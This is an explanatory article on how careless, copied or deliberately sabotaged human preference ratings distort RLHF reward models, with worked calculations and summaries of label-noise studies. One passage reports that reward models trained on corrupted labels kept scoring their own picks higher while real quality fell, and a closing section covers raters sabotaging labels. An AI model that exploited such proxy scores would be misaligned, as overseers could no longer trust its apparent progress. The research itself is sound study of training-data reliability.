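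OpenAI's comparison of its model's rankings with people's depended on people doing the ranking themselves. If they had copied their rankings from ChatGPT, OpenAI would have been comparing one of its models with another.

In much commercial rating work, the developer hasn't promised to consult anyone. A contractor who applies the developer's guide to a response is more like an inspector than a voter. A contractor who copies a language model's rating may break the contract and produce a bad label, but doesn't deprive the public of a say it was promised.

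### When people see a model's suggestion first

A rater can also look at a model's choice and then decide for themselves. Whether the result still counts as the rater's own judgment depends on how often raters choose differently from the model.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on a subjective task with 410 people on Prolific. In the main experiment, people read excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and chose which themes applied. One group worked unaided, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, either as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Five people in each group labeled each of the 200 excerpts.

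| Result | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions didn't save time, although people who saw them also had to rate their helpfulness. They felt more confident in their answers. They passed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they had not stopped reading.

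Some of the change may have been an improvement, if GPT-4 identified themes that raters had overlooked. But it also altered what a reader would conclude from the ratings. Unaided raters found that people cited data as a reason for their vaccine decision in four of the 200 excerpts, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found this in 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. Its average score was 0.47 out of 1 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, so its score was higher only because the people who saw its suggestions chose labels closer to its own.

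People also miss a model's mistakes on factual tasks. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people on Prolific review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, to control which ones were wrong. Each person reviewed ten tables, and the researchers measured accuracy on the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. They randomly varied three conditions:

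- **Effort:** Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this small difference disappeared in an analysis that took other characteristics into account.
- **First impressions:** The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. This had no clear effect on the later answers.
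- **Bonus:** Half could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. This had no clear effect either.

Accepting every suggestion would have produced an accuracy of 43%, so the reviewers caught many errors. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. People who viewed AI more favorably in an earlier survey also accepted more wrong suggestions, though the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

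Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many errors people would have made on their own. The rules may have been difficult even without a misleading figure on the screen. Schroeder and colleagues included an unaided group, which makes their study better evidence that suggestions change people's answers.

Neither experiment tested choices between two model responses. If raters react similarly when making those choices, they will probably correct a suggestion that rests on an obvious factual mistake but accept one that reflects the model's preferences. A developer could limit this influence by having raters record their own choice before they see the model's. If a rater then changes their answer, the developer will have a record of both.

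### Disclosed AI feedback and undisclosed copying

AI feedback has many of the same biases as copied ratings, but a developer who knows that a model made a label can look for them. For example, the judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment chose the first response 78% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of comparisons. A developer can show the model both orders and count a reversal as a tie, while a rater who copies a chatbot's choice has little reason to ask twice.

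The developer can also choose the judges, and can use several model families or avoid judges related to the models under comparison. Changing which families were on Awuni and colleagues' panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four equally. When raters copy from chatbots without disclosing it, the panel depends instead on which chatbots they prefer.

Knowing the source also lets the developer decide how much weight a label deserves. Suppose a sample of careful human ratings shows that a model picks the right response in 95% of factual comparisons and the one most people prefer in 60% of comparisons of tone. A standard rule for combining independent votes between two options gives each vote a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its odds of being right:

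- **Facts:** ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9
- **Tone:** ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.4

The model's label should therefore get about seven times as much weight on facts as on tone. Repeated labels from one model aren't independent, so the developer should count them roughly as one vote. A developer who thinks that ten labels copied from the model came from ten people will count them as ten votes.

Researchers who collect written answers already treat model-written ones differently when they notice them. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed such answers, 25 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analyzed them separately and 6 included them without special treatment. Some used more than one approach.

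A developer who discovers a flaw in a judge model can remove its labels or run the comparisons again with a better model. But ratings that paid raters copied from a language model stay in the data as human ratings, and the developer may use them to test the better model.

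## How do careless and copied ratings change the group's verdict and the trained model?

Careless ratings can make a group's preference look weaker than it is, and sometimes reverse it. The outcome depends on how many raters are careless, who they are, and whether they make the same mistakes. The calculations below use invented numbers because the true rates in commercial datasets are unknown.

### When everyone guesses equally often

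Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer response A. All raters judge a share η of their items with care and flip a coin on the rest, as in the model by Liu and colleagues. The share of labels for A is then:

recorded support = η × p + (1 − η) / 2

Suppose 80% of careful judgments favor A (p = 80%) and 60% of all judgments are careful (η = 0.6), while the rest are coin flips. Careful judgments contribute 48 percentage points and coin flips another 20, so A receives 68% of the labels. A still wins the majority, and with enough labels it always will, as long as η is above zero.

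But in the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, so reinforcement learning favors A less strongly. With a penalty strength of 1, idealized training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by 2.1 rather than 4.

Clear preferences shrink the most, as the table shows for η = 0.6.

| Support for A among careful raters | Recorded support | Score gap if all were careful | Recorded score gap |
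|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Recorded support for A can't rise above 80% here, because raters guess on 40% of the items and half of those guesses go to B. So a response that nearly everyone would reject as dangerous looks about as bad as one that a fifth of careful raters would prefer.

Collecting more labels helps the developer identify the winner. When the majority is narrow, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to be as confident as with careful raters. But the recorded gap stays too small no matter how many labels the developer buys.

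### When one side is less careful

Carelessness can change which response wins if it is more common among raters who prefer one response. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A but judge only 40% of their items carefully and choose at random on the rest, while the other 40% prefer B and judge every item carefully. A's supporters choose A on all of their careful items and half of the others, or 70% in total. A therefore receives 0.6 × 70% = 42% of all labels and loses, although most raters prefer it.

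If B's supporters are fully careful, A loses once its supporters guess on more than a third of their items. This could happen if a vendor hires in two countries where people have different tastes, and raters in one work under tighter deadlines.

Such a reversal does more damage than merely shrinking the margin. A should score 0.41 higher than B, but the labels put B ahead by 0.32. With a weak penalty of 0.1, the idealized training would multiply the odds of producing B by 25.

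### When raters copy the same model

Copying can reverse a verdict even if copiers are spread evenly among the raters. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, but a share k of them copy a model that always chooses B. A then receives 60% × (1 − k) of the labels, which falls below half when more than a sixth of raters copy. It takes more copying to reverse a larger majority.

| Support for A without copying | Share of copiers above which A loses |
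|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% |

The threshold also depends on who copies. Copying changes nothing if the copiers would all have chosen B anyway, but if they would all have chosen A, a 60% majority for A disappears once they make up more than 10% of the raters.

Sehgal and colleagues found that participants used ChatGPT for 1% of Prolific submissions. Copying at that rate would reverse only majorities below 50.5%. If a third of labels came from a model, as with the medical summaries in 2023, copying could reverse majorities of up to 75%. Neither rate comes from preference labels, so the real effect could lie outside this range.

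If the model chooses A instead, copying exaggerates the majority. With a third of raters copying, 60% support for A would appear as 73%.

### How many separate judgments a group provides

Shared errors also make a group less informative than its size suggests. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), n raters provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

independent raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

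With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between raters, 100 raters count as about nine independent ones. Hiring more people barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or ten. If 60% of the labels favor A, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 independent raters and 32 points for 100 correlated ones.

Copying could produce a correlation of this size. Suppose 32% of raters copy their answers from the same model, which chooses A about as often as people do on similar comparisons, and the rest judge independently. Two raters' answers are then correlated only when both copy, so the correlation is 0.32², or about 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

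### Fast workers supply more of the labels

Raters who work faster or longer have more influence on a dataset because they contribute more labels, and piece rates directly reward them for doing so. Suppose one rater takes a minute for each comparison and four others take four minutes each. In an hour, the fast rater submits 60 labels and the others submit 60 in total, so one of the five raters supplies half of the data. If the fast rater's commitment level is 0.4 and everyone else's is 1, the average is 0.88 per rater but only 0.70 per label.

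Roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data for HH-RLHF, one of the best-known preference datasets, which Anthropic published in 2022, when the researchers reviewed their most prolific workers (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Workers on Mechanical Turk also produced data much faster than those on Upwork, where the researchers could easily pay by the hour. Piece rates would be expected to have this effect, although the two platforms may also attract different people.

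Highly productive workers aren't necessarily careless. Bai and colleagues checked the writing of their most productive workers and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They expected good writers to be good judges too, but did not select people by the quality of their labels. They later compared some of the labels with their own choices and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

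Hourly pay does not prevent a few workers from producing much of the data, since some people work many more hours than others. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, 56 contractors paid by the hour wrote example answers and compared responses. Five of them provided about half of the data.

The labels in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) are spread more evenly across raters. They come from 3,603 people in five countries, who made a median of 67 comparisons each. The most active person completed 249 conversations, about ten times the median of 26.

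Survey researchers estimate how much unequal contributions matter by dividing 1 by the sum of each person's squared share. By this measure, the 56 WebGPT contractors had at most the variety of 18 people who contributed equally. If 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's data, that group had at most the variety of 31 equal contributors, no matter how many others supplied the rest. A developer can reduce the imbalance by capping the labels it accepts from each person, but then has to recruit and train more raters.

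### What happens when researchers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings on 100-point scales, rather than choices between two responses. In PRISM, people rated how much they liked a chatbot's answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer particular prompts.

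Some ratings were unstable. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The researchers identified three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points.

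To see how inconsistency affected the group's verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, then divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A low ratio means that the person gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

They report that removing the raters with high ratios raised average scores by about 13 points and, for 18.6% of prompts, reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. These effects are large, but details in the paper's appendix make them harder to interpret.

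To determine the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers do not explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. Removing half of the raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so we can't tell from these counts how many changes were due to inconsistency.

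The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average scores. If both halves rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The filter may also remove sincere raters. Suppose one rater gives a low harm score to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and a high score to a request for methods, while another gives both a high score. The first rater's scores vary more within the theme, so that rater is more likely to be removed, but may have read the prompts more closely. Removing such raters could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores on average.

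We can also learn fairly little about individual people from the ratio. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes accounted for over four times as much of the ratio's variation as differences between raters. Raters' age, education, politics and other characteristics hardly predicted it. The researchers acknowledge that strict filtering can discard valid ratings, and they did not test whether it improves a reward model.

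The researchers also recommend repeating identical items, which is fairer because raters can't be penalized for distinguishing between different items. Removing whole comparisons on which raters disagree is riskier. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, reports removing outlying ratings and comparisons with high disagreement, and cites this as one reason for the dataset's high reliability. Such filtering raises agreement whether the discarded ratings were careless or sincere.

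A rater's written reasons may not reveal an unstable judgment either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people on Prolific chose between AI responses and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one. The raters didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. The original choices may still have been careful, but a vendor can't assume that a plausible explanation shows why a rater chose a response.

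### Training on labels with added errors

Researchers usually study careless labels by taking an existing dataset and reversing some of its labels. Reversing 20% of the labels has the same average effect as replacing 40% with random guesses, since about half the guesses will be right by luck.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's judgments as correct, then trained a small language model on preference labels with different error rates. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing up to half of its labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%.

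| Labels answered at random | Equivalent share reversed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | Wu | Accuracy fell by 0.9 points |
| 25% | About 13% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Score fell from 84.3% to 80.4% |
| 50% | About 25% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Score fell to 75.7% |
| Up to 60% | Up to 30% | Gao and colleagues | Win rate fell by less than 10 points for each 10 points of reversed labels |
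| Above 80% | Above 40% | Gao and colleagues | Win rate fell by 20 to 30 points for each 10 points of reversed labels |
| 100% | 50% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Score fell to 53.2%, close to chance |

Training can apparently still help despite a good deal of random carelessness by raters. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it improved the language model slightly even when 45% of the labels were wrong, the error rate expected if raters guessed on nine items in ten.

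However, accuracy can hide part of the damage because it measures only how often the right response scores higher, not by how much. In Wu's experiment, reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores for the smaller reward model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one. In practice, equal carelessness leaves most winners unchanged but makes the margins much smaller. With 30% of its labels reversed, the smaller model still chose the right response more than 61% of the time.

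Wu also tested whether reward models trained on partly reversed labels could still pick good responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. Their advantage over randomly chosen responses shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared at 50%. But the scores that the models trained on reversed labels gave their own selections kept rising as the number of available responses grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like improvement.

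The added errors also made the reward model rely more on length, a cue that hurried raters may use too. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed.

It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons, the reward models lost nearly all of what they had learned. Reversing the labels on the clearest 30% did much less harm. Skimming causes errors mainly on close comparisons, so it may do more damage than guessing evenly across all items. But the experiment overstates the effect of skimming, because a skimmer who guesses would still get about half of the close comparisons right. Copying from a model with a consistent bias could come closer to a full reversal.

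These experiments used much smaller models than today's commercial systems. The original labels also contained errors, so it is hard to say how much total carelessness the models tolerated.

### Can training correct for bad labels?

A developer who knew the commitment level could undo the effect of equal carelessness by reversing the first formula:

corrected support = (recorded support − (1 − η) / 2) / η

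For the earlier example, this gives (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.6 = 80%, the true figure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build an equivalent correction into training. Their method replaces the usual penalty for a wrong prediction with:

penalty = −ln((exp(g) + a) / (exp(g) + 1))

Here g is the score gap in favor of the response the rater chose, and a is the share of reversed labels divided by the share of correct ones. If 20% of labels are reversed, a is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If no labels are reversed, a is zero and the formula is the ordinary penalty.

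The change mainly affects surprising labels. When the model scores A higher than B by 4, a label for B has an effect of 0.98 on the gap in ordinary training, close to the maximum of 1, but only 0.05 with a = 0.25. The label then has little influence on training, which helps if the rater clicked on the wrong response but not if the rater sincerely disagreed with most people.

Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, but developers can't observe the error rate and have to choose a value by hand. Wang and colleagues prove that too high a value does no harm if each comparison has one truly preferred response. If careful raters disagree, however, overestimating the error rate makes the minority look smaller than it is. Suppose careful raters prefer A by 80% to 20% and everyone guesses at random on 20% of items. A then receives 74% of the labels. A developer who assumes that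 raters guess on 40% of items would "correct" this to 90%, cutting the minority from 20% to 10%.

The correction also fails if one side's supporters are more careless than the other's. In the example where A's supporters were less careful, A received 42% of the labels instead of 60%. The average commitment level was 0.64, and a developer who applied the formula with that average would get 37.5%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 42%.

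*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem with uneven errors. The researchers reversed labels according to response length, which created a bias toward shorter responses. When at least 20% of labels were reversed, Dr.DPO, a method designed for unreliable labels, did worse than ordinary direct preference optimization. The performance of the paper's own method, which does not assume a particular pattern of errors, fell more gradually.

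Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also argue that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous items. Their method compares each rating with those of similar responses and drops a chosen share of the ratings, starting with those that fit worst. Gao and colleagues had found that a simpler filter, which kept only clear comparisons, helped when errors clustered on close comparisons but not when they were purely random. That filter judged clarity with the same reward model that defined the right answers, and a developer wouldn't have access to such a model.

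These methods can't reliably tell an error from an unusual opinion. Pan and colleagues used software to flag suspicious ratings in five public datasets, and it flagged 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another dataset of human preferences. If nearly half of a dataset's preferences were reversed, the dataset would contain almost no information about what people want, so many of the flagged ratings are probably sincere or hard to predict. The common estimate that 20% to 40% of preference labels are "noisy" has the same weakness, because it counts disagreement with a reference, such as an expert's choice, as an error.

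Copied ratings could mislead such a filter even more. If many raters copy one model, its choices become the usual answer for similar responses. The copied ratings will then appear reliable, and the filter may remove the people who judged for themselves.

### Deliberately bad ratings

Some raters give bad answers on purpose. The contractor who told Cox about random and deliberately bad choices meant the bad ones to sabotage the models' training, but doubted that they had much effect.

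In a large project with evenly shared work, the contractor is probably right. Suppose careful raters prefer A by 80% to 20%, and one rater in 100 always chooses the opposite of their real preference. A's recorded support falls from 80% to 79.4%. If that rater chose at random instead, the drop would be half as large, to 79.7%.

A saboteur has more influence when few people do most of the work. If 20 raters split 80% of the labels equally, a saboteur among them supplies 4%, and A's support falls to 77.6%. If only three specialists rate answers on a narrow medical topic, one saboteur could lower it to 60%. If only the saboteur labels a comparison, no other rater can outvote them. The reward model then has to learn the right preference from similar comparisons, which may be scarce on a specialized topic.
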